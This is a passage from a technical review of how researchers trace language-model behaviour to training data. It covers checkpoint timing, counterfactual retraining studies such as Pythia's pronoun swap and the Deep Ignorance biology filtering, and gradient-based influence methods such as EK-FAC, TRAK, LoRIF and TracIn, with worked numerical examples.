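Two changes during training can seem simultaneous if no checkpoint was saved between them. Only one of Pythia's regular checkpoints, step 2,000, falls within the period Olsson and colleagues identified, from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. Dahiya and Blondin's denser run has 24 checkpoints in that period, but only for one small model. Olmo 2's early-training release, which *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) uses, has a checkpoint only every 1,000 steps, or about 2.1 billion tokens.

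In some studies, the first checkpoint tested comes too late in training to show a mechanism forming. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) examines how Olmo 2 models learn to reuse labels given in a prompt. The models could already copy a repeated label at the first checkpoints tested, after 21 billion tokens for the one-billion-parameter model and 42 billion for the seven-billion one, so the study cannot show when copying emerged. Between 315 and 839 billion tokens, the smaller model learned to withhold a label when none was repeated. The ability to find the right label by category appeared last, and only in the larger model.

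Widely spaced checkpoints also make it hard to tell how abrupt a change is. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) uses 45 Olmo 2 checkpoints and reports that heads that retrieve information from a long input appear abruptly. The checkpoints are about 86 billion tokens apart on average, more than a quarter of an entire Pythia run.

A behaviour may also come and go repeatedly during pretraining, as *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes in Olmo 3 and Apertus models. When a prompt reversed the labels for positive and negative reviews, some checkpoints followed the prompt and others kept to the usual labels. On the study's tests, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model generalised better after 4.5 trillion tokens than after 4.9 trillion. Someone who tested only those two checkpoints could mistake a temporary fluctuation for a lasting decline.

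The choice of checkpoints affects crosscoders too. He et al. found that 24% of the readout features in the one-billion-parameter Pythia model peaked early and then faded. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, the figure fell to 0.02%.

### Linking a mechanism to its training data

Frequent checkpoints can show when a mechanism appeared, but not which text produced it. Researchers can use the data order to narrow the search to the batches between two checkpoints, but earlier text may also have contributed.

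Another experiment by He and colleagues shows that the timing of a feature's peak can be misleading. They trained three 31-million-parameter models from the same initial parameters on the same data in the same order, and changed only the readout's learning rate. The typical readout feature peaked at step 128 with the lowest rate, step 64 with the middle rate and step 32 with the highest. A researcher who looked for the cause in the batches just before the peak would have chosen different text for each model.

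Olsson and colleagues trained some of their small models on a different dataset and saw induction heads and in-context learning develop in the same way, so induction heads don't seem to depend on particular documents in one corpus. Repeated names and phrases, which occur in almost any large collection of text, may be enough for them to form, but Olsson and colleagues did not test that.

Tigges and colleagues suggest that models first learn the skills that are useful most often. This could explain why Pythia models of different sizes, all trained on the same text, developed similar components at similar times. But the models also shared an architecture and most of their training recipe, and the researchers did not vary the data.

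Kouwenhoven and colleagues checked Olmo 2's training data and confirmed that it did not contain their exact false-belief test scenarios. They suspect that the model instead learned about false beliefs from ordinary uses of "thinks", since people often choose that verb when a belief is wrong or uncertain. Stories in the test's standard format may also have contributed. To check this, they propose pretraining models on a corpus without such stories.

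## Retraining models on altered data

Counterfactual retraining means training a model on altered data, such as pretraining it on a corpus without false-belief stories. It is the reference test for claims about training data because influence is defined by what would have happened with different data. Retraining lets researchers observe that outcome, which other methods only estimate.

### What a retraining experiment needs

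To retrain a model from scratch, a researcher needs the training data in its original order, the training code and settings, and enough computing power for another full run. To repeat only the last part of training, the researcher also needs a checkpoint, including the optimizer state, from the point where the data change begins.

If a researcher loads only the parameters from a checkpoint, Adam's running averages restart from zero, and the first updates differ from the original ones even when the data is the same. The learning rate also has to continue from its value at that checkpoint. A researcher can check the setup by resuming the run on unaltered data, which should reproduce the original final model apart from rounding differences. If it doesn't, the altered run may differ from the original partly for reasons unrelated to the data.

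### Pythia's pronoun experiment

Biderman and colleagues tested whether Pythia models would show less gender bias if they had seen fewer masculine pronouns. They used the deduplicated models with 70 million, 410 million, 1.4 billion and 6.9 billion parameters:

1. They took each model's checkpoint and optimizer state from 21 billion tokens before the end of training. This left about 10,000 of the 143,000 steps, or 7% of the run.
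2. They replaced masculine pronouns in the remaining data with feminine ones and kept the rest of the text and its order the same.
3. They resumed training on the altered text until the end of the run.
4. They compared the results with the original models on two tests of gender bias, and on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage.
5. They repeated the experiment with the 1.4-billion-parameter model from 63 billion tokens before the end, or 21% of the run.

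The team had to adapt both bias tests because other researchers had designed them for different kinds of model. Each WinoBias sentence mentions people in two occupations. In one example, a mover asks a librarian where the books are. In the adapted test, the model chooses "him" or "her" to replace "the librarian", and "her" counts as the stereotyped answer. A score of 1 means the model always prefers the stereotyped pronoun, and 0.5 means no bias. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences, one more stereotyped than the other, and measures how often the model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability.

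The WinoBias score fell in every altered run, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model went from favouring the stereotyped pronouns to favouring the opposite ones. Bias on CrowS-Pairs also fell at all four sizes, most clearly in the larger models, which had been more biased to begin with. The altered models did almost as well as the originals on LAMBADA, so the change did little damage to their general ability to predict text.

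This is direct evidence that pronouns seen late in training affect these scores. It is less clear what the scores measure, because the altered text contained far more feminine pronouns and a model might have become more likely to choose "her" for any occupation. On a test with equal numbers of male- and female-stereotyped answers, a model that always chose "her" would score 0.5 and appear unbiased. That could explain a fall towards 0.5 but not a reversal. Biderman and colleagues suggest that larger models learn more complex relationships between occupations and pronouns, but they did not test this.

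Larger models also score as less biased on WinoBias but more biased on CrowS-Pairs, and the team suggests greater capacity as the explanation for both results. The tests may be measuring different things.

CrowS-Pairs scores also fluctuated during training, and the team could not tell whether the models' bias was really changing or the test was unreliable. Van der Wal and colleagues later found that scores on gender-bias tests, including CrowS-Pairs, varied widely between seeds. They suspected that the tests were at fault and may have too few questions or poor ones. The size of any single change in the pronoun experiment is therefore weak evidence. The fall in scores at all four model sizes is stronger evidence, although it would happen by chance one time in 16 if each score were equally likely to rise or fall.

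The experiment also doesn't show what would happen if the whole corpus had different pronouns. The altered models had processed at least the first 79% of their training text, and in most cases the first 93%, with the original pronouns. Models tend to retain recent text better, which could exaggerate the effect of a late change. But the learning rate was close to its minimum by then, which could reduce the effect.

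### Removing hazardous biology text

Filtering a corpus before training starts avoids this problem. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this to test whether a model trained without text on topics related to biological weapons would lack knowledge relevant to them. They trained models with the architecture of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of mid-training data.

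The simplest filter was a list of 6,178 technical terms. It removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. A more selective version sent these documents to a classifier and removed only those classified as being on the target topics. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, whether or not their data was filtered.

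The researchers tested the models on harmless questions about related biology. In one version of the test, the prompt listed all four possible answers. In the other, the researchers measured the probability the model gave each answer without listing the others in the prompt. Guessing would score 25% on both.

| Pretraining filter | Mid-training filter | Biology, all answers shown | Biology, answers scored separately | Average on general tests |
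|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list | Term list | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list | Term list and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Term list and classifier | Term list and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Term list and classifier | Term list | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

Filtering brought the models close to chance when researchers scored each answer separately, but not when the models saw all four at once. Clues in the answers probably explain part of the difference. The longest answer was correct 46% of the time in the original question set. The researchers removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone, but subtler clues may have remained.

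Filtering might also have removed exam-style text and left the models with less practice at multiple-choice questions. To check this, the researchers trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 such questions. Both improved by about two points on the biology test, so a lack of practice does not explain the gap.

Adding the classifier in pretraining kept some documents that the term list alone would have removed, but biology scores fell by about as much as with the term list alone. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the documents that both filters flagged. That group is still very large, since the term list alone removed about 35 million pretraining documents, and the experiment cannot show which documents mattered most.

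A model can score badly because it lacks the knowledge or because it fails to use it. To tell which, O'Brien and colleagues trained the finished models further on scientific papers about the missing topics. The filtered models resisted learning the material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Models whose knowledge had been suppressed after pretraining with existing methods withstood less than a tenth as much training. This suggests that the filtered models had never learned much of the material, although they could still use such information when a prompt supplied it.

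Removing text may work less well for explaining a model's general tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with two studies that filtered out toxic or other harmful text. In both, after safety training, models trained on the filtered data were sometimes easier to attack than models trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise knowledge depends on a small part of the corpus, while a tendency such as toxicity does not need such specific text, but they have not tested this directly.

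The researchers also rewrote papers to contain false biology and added them to the mid-training data, hoping to suppress the real knowledge more than filtering alone did. The false papers gave no clear further benefit and often raised scores on the biology test, possibly because they made the model familiar enough with the subject to use clues in the questions.

### Planting passages at random

Researchers can also add text to the training data to measure its effects. *Hubble* describes models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, trained on either 100 or 500 billion tokens. For each combination, the team trained one standard model and one with book passages, biographies and test questions added to its data.

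The team randomly assigned passages to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, with fewer levels for smaller datasets. In an ordinary corpus, it is hard to tell whether a model memorised a sentence because it was simple or because it was repeated. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, as in a medical trial, so researchers can attribute a difference in memorisation to the number of copies. The passages with no copies are a control group within the same model.

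To make the counts accurate, the team removed 7,540 ordinary documents that matched planted text, placed every passage between existing documents, and never split a passage across two training sequences. The copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus in total, and the team found no loss of general ability.

The planted passages led to several findings:

- **Corpus size:** The same number of copies generally produced weaker memorisation in a model trained on 500 billion tokens than in one trained on 100 billion.
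- **Timing:** The team trained six more models with the planted text confined to one half or one quarter of the run. When it appeared only in the first quarter, the finished model had not retained it. When it appeared only in the last quarter, the model memorised more than when the same text was spread across the run.
- **Personal details:** After 16 copies of an invented biography, the 8-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus could supply a missing detail almost every time if the prompt contained most of the others. It did much worse when the prompt contained only the name.
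- **Test questions:** A single copy was enough to raise accuracy on planted questions from three benchmarks. But there was little or no improvement on other questions from the same benchmarks, and accuracy on unseen WinoGrande questions fell.

The last result differs from the MuSR experiment on Olmo 3, where scores on unseen questions also improved. Planted text was a much smaller share of the training data in *Hubble*, which may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different models and benchmarks.

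The number of copies needed for memorisation depends on how it is measured. Four copies of a Wikipedia passage were enough to measurably lower the loss on that passage in the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens. A test of exact recitation detected a difference only at 16 copies.

Planting many kinds of text in one model takes fewer training runs, but one kind could affect how well the model memorises another. The team therefore trained three smaller models, each with only one of the three main kinds of planted text, and got matching results. This supports the average findings for each kind, though individual passages could still affect one another.

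### Comparing whole corpora with small models

Developers often choose a corpus by training small models on several candidates and picking the one that gives the best scores. Checking whether that corpus is also best for a larger model requires training larger models on the rejected corpora. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) did this with 25 corpora, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and three seeds, training 1,050 models in total.

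They compared the corpora in pairs and calculated:

decision accuracy = pairs in which the small models picked the better corpus / all pairs

The better corpus in each pair was the one with the higher average score on ten benchmarks across three runs at 1 billion parameters. Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the better corpus in about 80% of the 300 pairs formed from 25 corpora, whereas guessing would be right half the time. These smaller models took roughly 2% of the compute of a billion-parameter run. Eight methods that fitted trends across several model sizes did no better for the same compute.

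The choice of score also mattered. The small models almost never solved problems from two coding benchmarks, so their accuracy barely differed between corpora. When Magnusson and colleagues instead scored the models by the probability they assigned to the correct answer, decision accuracy on these benchmarks rose to about 80%.

Most of the corpora differ in several ways, so a higher score does not show which difference was responsible. Some comparisons are more specific, such as those between models trained on Dolma 1.7 with and without its Reddit text, or with and without its code. These pairs can measure the effect of a whole source, at least in models of up to a billion parameters.

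### Differences between runs on the same data

If two models differ after training on different data, the data may not be the reason. Magnusson and colleagues found that benchmark scores at 1 billion parameters could have a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points between seeds. When researchers compare average scores from n independent runs on each of two datasets, the uncertainty in the difference is:

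standard error = standard deviation between runs × √(2 / n)

As a rough rule, a difference has to be about twice its standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. With a standard deviation of 2 points:

| Runs on each dataset | Standard error (points) | Difference needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 32 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

One retrained model cannot isolate a one-point effect. Detecting it could take 64 runs, or about a million GPU-hours if each run used as much compute as a model in *Deep Ignorance*. Many scores vary less between runs than this estimate assumes, but van der Wal and colleagues found that individual answers vary more, so a changed answer to one question is weak evidence about the data. They also found two low-scoring outlier runs. If a run on altered data scored that low, a researcher could easily blame the alteration.

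The main result of *Deep Ignorance* is large enough to be convincing. Averaged over the two biology tests, the unfiltered model scored 39.7%, while the four filtered models scored between 29.9% and 31.0%. Smaller differences in the study are harder to interpret. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a story, one filtered model scored 54.1% and the unfiltered model 47.1%, though there is no obvious reason why removing biology would help. The paper reports 51.9% for the unfiltered model in a separate comparison, so the gap may have had little to do with the training data.

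Resuming from a shared checkpoint reduces this noise, because both runs have the same starting parameters and most of the same history. Some noise remains, since even an irrelevant change to the text can slightly change the course of training. A useful control would be to replace unrelated words in the same number of places and measure how much the bias scores change. Biderman and colleagues did not report such a control, and they used only one original run at each size, so models with other seeds might respond differently.

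Planting text at random also helps with variation between training runs, because planted and unplanted passages share the same model and anything unusual about that run affects both groups. Differences between passages still add noise, but researchers can reduce it by planting more passages, which takes much less compute than training more models. They would still need to train with other seeds to find out how much the effect varies between runs.

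### What each method costs and can establish

| Method | Example of cost | What it can establish | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 15,632 H100 GPU-hours for one 6.9-billion-parameter model from O'Brien and colleagues | The effect of changing data throughout training | Too expensive to repeat often |
| Resuming from a checkpoint | About 2,300 A100 GPU-hours for the last 7% of Pythia's 6.9-billion-parameter run | The effect of changing the text in one part of an existing run | Leaves the earlier text unchanged |
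| Planting text in advance | One full training run for many passages, as in *Hubble* | The effect of the number and timing of copies | Covers only text chosen before training |

The first two compute figures are not directly comparable, because the H100 is a newer and faster GPU than the A100. The saving is clearer within Pythia, where the five resumed runs would take about 4,550 GPU-hours at the developers' reported speeds, compared with about 50,800 for five full runs. Some research groups can still do full retraining. O'Brien and colleagues did all their pretraining under a contract worth $476,000. Magnusson and colleagues needed about 820,000 H100 GPU-hours for their models, but others can now use those models to test new prediction methods without repeating the training.

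Researchers can't plant text in the original training run to study a behaviour they first notice in the finished model. Resuming from a late checkpoint with altered data is a first test that takes less compute than full retraining, but if it shows no effect, the relevant text may have influenced the model earlier in training. Full retraining can show whether it did, if the effect is large enough to distinguish from variation between random seeds. All three methods require researchers to choose which text to alter, and all take too much compute to search billions of documents for the ones behind a behaviour.

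## How gradients are used to estimate the influence of a training example

Gradient-based attribution estimates how removing a training example would affect a model, without retraining it. Its best-known form, the influence function, comes from statistics, where researchers in the 1970s and 1980s used it to check how much a fitted model depended on single data points. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) applied it to neural networks.

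### Deriving the influence function

Removing an example outright is a large change, so the derivation starts with a small one. It gives one example slightly more weight and works out how far the best parameters move. It uses these symbols:

- n is the number of training examples, and z is the example in question.
- R(θ) is the average training loss when the parameters are θ, and θ₀ is the finished model's parameters, which make R as low as possible.
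- g is the gradient of the loss on z at θ₀.
- q is the gradient of the loss on the query, which is the output the researcher wants to explain.
- H is the Hessian of R at θ₀. This matrix of second derivatives has one row and one column per parameter, and it describes curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move.

The derivation has five steps:

1. Give z a small extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε × (loss on z). Call the new best parameters θ₀ + Δ.
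2. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so the gradient of R and ε times the gradient on z must sum to zero at θ₀ + Δ.
3. The gradient of R was zero at θ₀, so after a small move Δ it is about HΔ. The gradient on z is still about g. This gives HΔ + εg ≈ 0.
4. Solving for the move gives Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ g, where H⁻¹ is the inverse of H.
5. A small move Δ changes the query's loss by about qᵀΔ, the sum of the products of matching entries. The change is therefore −ε qᵀ H⁻¹ g.

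The minus sign appears because training moves against the gradient. Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The two minus signs cancel:

loss on the query without z − loss on the query with z ≈ (1/n) × qᵀ H⁻¹ g

As in the earlier definition of influence, a positive value means that z helped, but papers differ on the sign. Koh and Liang's score is the effect of adding weight to an example on the loss, so a helpful example has a negative score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign, so a positive score means that removing the example should lower the model's confidence. Many papers also leave out 1/n, which is the same for every example and so does not affect the ranking.

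The inverse Hessian accounts for how sharply the loss on the rest of the training data rises when the parameters change. Suppose a model has two parameters, with a curvature of 10 for the first and 0.1 for the second, and the query's gradient is (1, 1). One training example has the gradient (3, 0) and another has (1, 1). Their dot products with the query's gradient are 3 and 2, so the first example seems more influential. Dividing each parameter's term by its curvature before adding gives 0.3 and 10.1 instead. The order reverses because changing the second parameter raises the training loss very little.

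Koh and Liang showed the effect of leaving out the inverse Hessian using a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image with the same label as the test image seemed helpful, although many were harmful.

### Testing the formula on three numbers

The earlier model that predicts the mean of {2, 4, 9} is simple enough to check by hand. It ends at θ = 5, where the gradient on the 9 is −4. The second derivative of its loss, ½(θ − z)², is 1 for every point, so H = 1. The formula predicts that removing the 9 moves the model by:

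(1/3) × 1 × (−4) = −1.33

The true change, from 5 to 3, is −2.

The estimate is too small because H still includes the curvature of the removed point. At θ = 5, the gradients of the remaining points, 2 and 4, sum to 4. Each of these points has a curvature of 1, so dividing 4 by their total curvature of 2 gives the correct distance, but the formula divides by 3. For a mean of n points, the true change is always n/(n − 1) times the estimate. This factor is 1.5 for three points and about 1.01 for a hundred.

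In larger models, the gap depends on more than the number of examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) multiplies the estimate by 1/(1 − h), where h is the example's leverage, roughly the share of the curvature that the example supplies in its own direction. In the mean model, each point supplies a third of the curvature, so the factor is again 1.5.

When a model has about as many parameters as training examples, one example can supply much of the curvature in some direction, even in a large dataset. Rubinstein and Hopkins tested simple classifiers, including one with 2,048 input features and 1,800 training images. The standard formula typically underestimated the effect of removing examples, while the corrected formula came close to the result of retraining. A seven-billion-parameter language model may well have more parameters than its corpus has documents,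 so a large corpus alone does not make this underestimate negligible.

The formula also approximates the query's loss by a straight line, which adds a second error. These are the estimated influences of the 9 on the same three test cases as before, beside the true ones:

| Test case | Estimate | True influence |
|---|---|---|
| Another 9 | +5.33 | +10 |
| A 2 | −4 | −4 |
| A 4 | −1.33 | 0 |

The estimate for the 2 is right only because the two errors cancel. If we use the correct shift of −2 but keep the straight-line approximation, the estimates become 8, −6 and −2, all too low by 2. Halving the shift cuts this error to a quarter.

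The influence of a group of examples is harder to estimate because the formula adds up the individual estimates. For removing both 2 and 4, this gives 1 + 0.33 = 1.33, but the true shift is 4. Rubinstein and Hopkins's correction gives 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, half the true shift. Recalculating the curvature without both points gives 4, but the researcher would have to repeat that calculation for every group.

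### What breaks for language models

The derivation depends on conditions that large language models do not meet:

- **Training has not converged.** Developers usually stop after a planned number of tokens, while the loss is still falling slightly. The average gradient is then not zero at θ₀, as step 3 requires.
- **The loss is not convex.** A convex loss curves upwards in every direction, like a bowl. A neural network's loss can be flat in some directions, in which case H has no inverse. It can also curve downwards in others, where the formula predicts a move the wrong way.
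- **The Hessian is too large.** For seven billion parameters it has 49 billion billion entries, which would take up about 98 exabytes at two bytes each.

Koh and Liang avoided storing H by using a standard method that multiplies H by a vector with about as much computation as calculating a gradient. Repeating this multiplication gives an estimate of H⁻¹q. This is the slow step, but it has to run only once per query, and researchers can then multiply the estimate by each training gradient. When the curvature was negative in some directions, Koh and Liang also added a positive number, the damping λ, to the curvature in every direction.

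Later work usually replaces H with G + λI, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix and λI is the damping term. G combines how each parameter changes the model's outputs with how the loss curves as those outputs change. The usual loss for predicting tokens is convex in the outputs, though not in the parameters, so G has no directions of negative curvature. The damping then makes the curvature positive in every direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae et al., 2023) uses this version.

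The substitution changes the question that the formula answers. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, identified what it measures and named it the proximal Bregman response function. Instead of training from scratch, imagine starting at the finished model and minimising:

average change in outputs + (λ/2) × squared change in parameters + ε × loss on z

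A Bregman divergence measures the change in outputs. It is the gap between the loss on each training example and the loss's tangent line at the current output. For squared error, it is half the squared change in the output. The first two terms are never negative, and both are zero at the finished model, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains. The finished model is therefore already a minimum when ε is zero, even if the original training had not converged, and the derivation can start from there.

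*Steering by Influence* (2026) points out that, for this new problem, the formula with G + λI gives the exact effect of a very small change in a training example's weight. The formula measures how the current model would change if its developers made it slightly worse at one example while keeping its other outputs and its parameters close to what they are now.

The formula's prediction can differ a lot from the result of retraining. Suppose the mean model started above 6 and training on {2, 4, 9} stopped early at θ = 6. Without damping, the formula predicts that removing the 9 would move θ to 5. Training to convergence on {2, 4} would give 3, partly because it would also complete the training that had stopped early. This fits Wei and colleagues' argument that we can learn from the final model how sensitive it is to an example, but not what role the example played in the original run.

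The choice of λ also affects the ranking. A very large λ makes the curvature nearly the same in every direction, so the examples are ranked as they would be by plain gradient products. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) follow a common recommendation to set λ to a tenth of the average curvature for one of the methods they test, but a different setting worked better for their own method.

### Approximating curvature with EK-FAC

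Grosse and colleagues estimate the curvature with EK-FAC, which relies on the form gradients take in linear layers. These layers hold most of a neural network's parameters, and each multiplies a vector of inputs by a matrix of weights. Each token's contribution to the gradient of that matrix consists of every entry of the layer's input multiplied by every entry of the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The layer's full gradient is the sum of these contributions over all tokens.

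EK-FAC first treats a layer's input vector and output-gradient vector as statistically independent, which lets it describe the layer's curvature with one matrix for each. The largest layers in the seven-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model have 4,096 values on one side and 11,008 on the other, or about 45 million weights. A full curvature matrix for one such layer would have about two quadrillion entries, while the two smaller matrices have 138 million in total. Inverting the two smaller matrices separately gives the inverse of the whole approximation. EK-FAC then adjusts the curvature in each main direction to fit the actual gradients better.

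The method ignores curvature between layers and does not store training gradients. Li and colleagues used it to score 232,585 training sequences for 487 queries on GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters. The stored curvature took only 2.1 gibibytes, but scoring took about 20 hours because the software had to recompute all the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues compress the queries' gradients so that they can score many queries in one pass over the training text.

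### Shrinking the gradients

Storing the training gradients would make later queries much faster, but even for a seven-billion-parameter model, each gradient takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per entry. Storing one gradient for each document in a corpus of 1.26 billion would take about 17.6 exabytes.

TRAK reduces each gradient to a much shorter vector by random projection. Each number in the short vector is a randomly weighted sum of the gradient's entries. For example, the gradients (3, 1) and (2, −1) have a dot product of 6 − 1 = 5. If both random weights are 1, the gradients become 4 and 1, and their product is 4. If the weights are 1 and −1, they become 2 and 3, and their product is 6. The average of the two products is 5, the original dot product. With enough random sums, the short vectors approximately preserve the dot products that attribution needs. TRAK also calculates the curvature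 matrix from the short vectors, which makes the matrix far smaller.

TRAK uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), in some of its calculations, where p is the probability of the correct token. The ordinary gradient is 1 − p times the size of the log-odds gradient. If the model gives a token a probability of 0.99, the ordinary gradient is only 1% as large, so a document can get a low score because the model has learned its content well. TRAK restores the factor of 1 − p before producing its scores. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose leaving that factor out. They also propose using only a document's highest-scoring tokens, so that the rest of a long text does not obscure one relevant sentence.

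The random weights can take up too much space. Compressing one of Olmo 3's largest layers to 2,752 numbers in a single step would need about 124 billion of them. LoGra instead compresses the two vectors behind each token's gradient separately, so the software never has to build the full gradient. It reduces 4,096 values to 32 and 11,008 to 86, which also gives 2,752 numbers (32 × 86) but needs only about 1.1 million random weights. TrackStar uses the same kind of compression. It also normalises the gradients and can adapt its curvature estimate to the type of query, because it was designed for tracing facts.

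### Low-rank storage in LoRIF

Li and colleagues' method, LoRIF, compresses LoGra's output further. For the layer above, LoGra leaves a table of 32 by 86 numbers. LoRIF replaces this table with a rank-1 approximation, which consists of one list of 32 numbers and another of 86 whose products come as close as possible to the whole table, so it stores only 118 numbers.

The table below uses the storage sizes that Li and colleagues report for 2.2 million fine-tuning examples from Olmo 3. The last column gives estimates for the larger corpus, assuming the same storage per document.

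| What the software stores | Per example | 2.2 million examples | 1.26 billion documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient | 14 GB | 31 petabytes | 17.6 exabytes |
| LoGra | 0.8 MB | 1.8 terabytes | 1 petabyte |
| LoRIF, same projection | 39 KB | 87 GB | 50 terabytes |
| LoRIF, larger projection | 316 KB | 695 GB | 400 terabytes |

The rank-1 approximation is crude, keeping only 31–39% of the compressed gradients' squared size in Olmo 3. But storing less of each gradient leaves room for a larger projection, which Li and colleagues found more than made up for the loss. In their short test of whether training on the top-ranked examples helps with the query, LoRIF with the larger projection scored 1.8 times as high as LoGra and used less than half the space.

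A larger projection also enlarges the curvature matrix, which grows with the square of the number of values kept and can exceed 80 gigabytes for one layer of GPT-2 small. LoRIF therefore keeps only the directions in which the training gradients vary most (256 per layer for Olmo 3) and uses the damping λ alone for the rest.

Researchers still have to calculate every gradient once. Li and colleagues needed about 68 hours on one H200 GPU to do this for the 2.2 million examples, each cut to at most 1,024 tokens. At the same speed, 1.26 billion documents would take about 39,000 GPU-hours. The software must then read the whole store for each batch of queries. A batch of 1,000 queries took 13 minutes with LoGra and 36 seconds with the smaller version of LoRIF.

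In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation required by using only the model's last four blocks of layers and ignoring curvature. Their method processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. They argue that they do not need curvature because they only rank examples. But curvature can change a ranking, as the two-parameter example shows, so this shortcut needs to be tested for each use.

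Another approach does not compute gradients for the training texts. The product qᵀH⁻¹g stays the same if q and g change places, so researchers can update the model on the query and measure how the loss on each training text changes. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, make ten updates that raise the query's probability and, separately, ten that lower it. They then rank training texts by the absolute difference in loss between the two resulting models, which does not show whether a text helped or hurt. The method stores nothing for each document, but every query requires running both models over all the candidate texts.

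### Following the training path

TracIn uses checkpoints from during training instead of estimating curvature. If the model makes one simple update on example z with learning rate η, its parameters move by −ηg and the query's loss falls by about η × qᵀg. TracIn adds up this quantity over several checkpoints:

score = sum over checkpoints of learning rate × (query gradient · training gradient)

One method estimates influence by calculating the loss gradients for the training example and the test example at each saved checkpoint, then summing the dot products of each pair. This suits training that goes through the same data many times. In pretraining, a model may process a document only once, so most terms in the sum would represent updates on that document that never happened.

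TracIn also has no term for how later training changes the effect of an update. Take the earlier example in which θ starts at 0 and moves halfway towards 2, then 4, then 9, ending at 5.75:

| Point | Shift when processed | Change to the final model if left out |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 3.25 | 3.25 |

Every later step halves the difference that an earlier one made. Methods that unroll the training path include this effect. For each update after the one on z, they multiply by a factor that depends on the curvature H at that step:

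influence ≈ η × qᵀ (I − η′H′) … (I − η″H″) g

I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and the marks stand for the values at later steps. In the example, η is ½ and H is 1, so each factor is ½. For the point 2, the initial shift of 1 becomes 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25, which matches the table exactly. For a neural network the result is approximate, and Deng, Hu and colleagues (*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, 2026) find that the error grows with the learning rate and the number of later steps.

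Unrolling and influence functions agree in the special case where the curvature stays constant and the example is used at every step until training settles. The latest update counts in full, the one before it has shrunk once, the one before that twice, and so on. With η = ½ and H = 1, the effects add up to ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which approaches 1. In general, the sum approaches H⁻¹, the same inverse as in the influence function, so the result doesn't depend on the path training took to settle.

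SOURCE is a compromise between the two approaches. It divides the training run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each one, so it needs some checkpoints but not a record of every step.

MAGIC calculates how the query's loss would change with a training example's weight by differentiating backwards through every update in the training run. The estimate therefore accounts for the path that training actually took, but the software must be able to reproduce every step, including the batches and the optimizer's calculations. The estimate is still a derivative, so it can be wrong when removing an example has a large effect.

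In-Run Data Shapley calculates its scores while the model trains. A Shapley value is an example's average contribution over every order in which the examples could join the dataset. If either of two documents is enough to teach a fact, removing just one has no effect, but each has a Shapley value of one half. Calculating these values exactly would require training on every possible subset of the data, which is impossible, so the method approximates each example's contribution to each update and adds these up over the run. *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution* (Gu, Pang and Shen, 2026) notes that the method needs only one backward pass, the calculation that already produces the gradients. However, researchers have to choose the queries before training or repeat the run.

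### When checkpoints and optimizer state matter

In theory, an influence function depends only on where the minimum is, not on the path training took to reach it. Simple gradient descent and Adam would both take the mean model to 5, so intermediate checkpoints and optimizer state would add nothing. Methods that follow the path need checkpoints because they measure what happened during training.

| Method | Evidence from the run | Main simplification |
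|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and learning rates | Ignores curvature and the fading of earlier updates |
| EK-FAC | Final checkpoint | Treats layers separately and splits each layer's curvature in two |
| TRAK | One or a few final checkpoints | Compresses gradients at random |
| LoGra, TrackStar | Final checkpoint | Compress each layer and treat layers separately |
| LoRIF | Final checkpoint | Also keeps only the main patterns in gradients and curvature |
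| SOURCE | Checkpoints from several stages | Treats each stage as uniform |
| MAGIC | A run that software can replay exactly | Uses a derivative to estimate a full removal |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Access during training | Scores each update separately |

All of these methods also need the training examples. The optimizer state matters when a method tries to reproduce real updates, because the Adam optimizer divides each entry of the gradient by that parameter's usual gradient size. If one parameter typically has gradients of about 10 and another of about 0.1, simple gradient descent moves the first parameter about 100 times as far as the second, while Adam moves both by similar amounts. Removing an example also changes later updates through Adam's running averages of past gradients.

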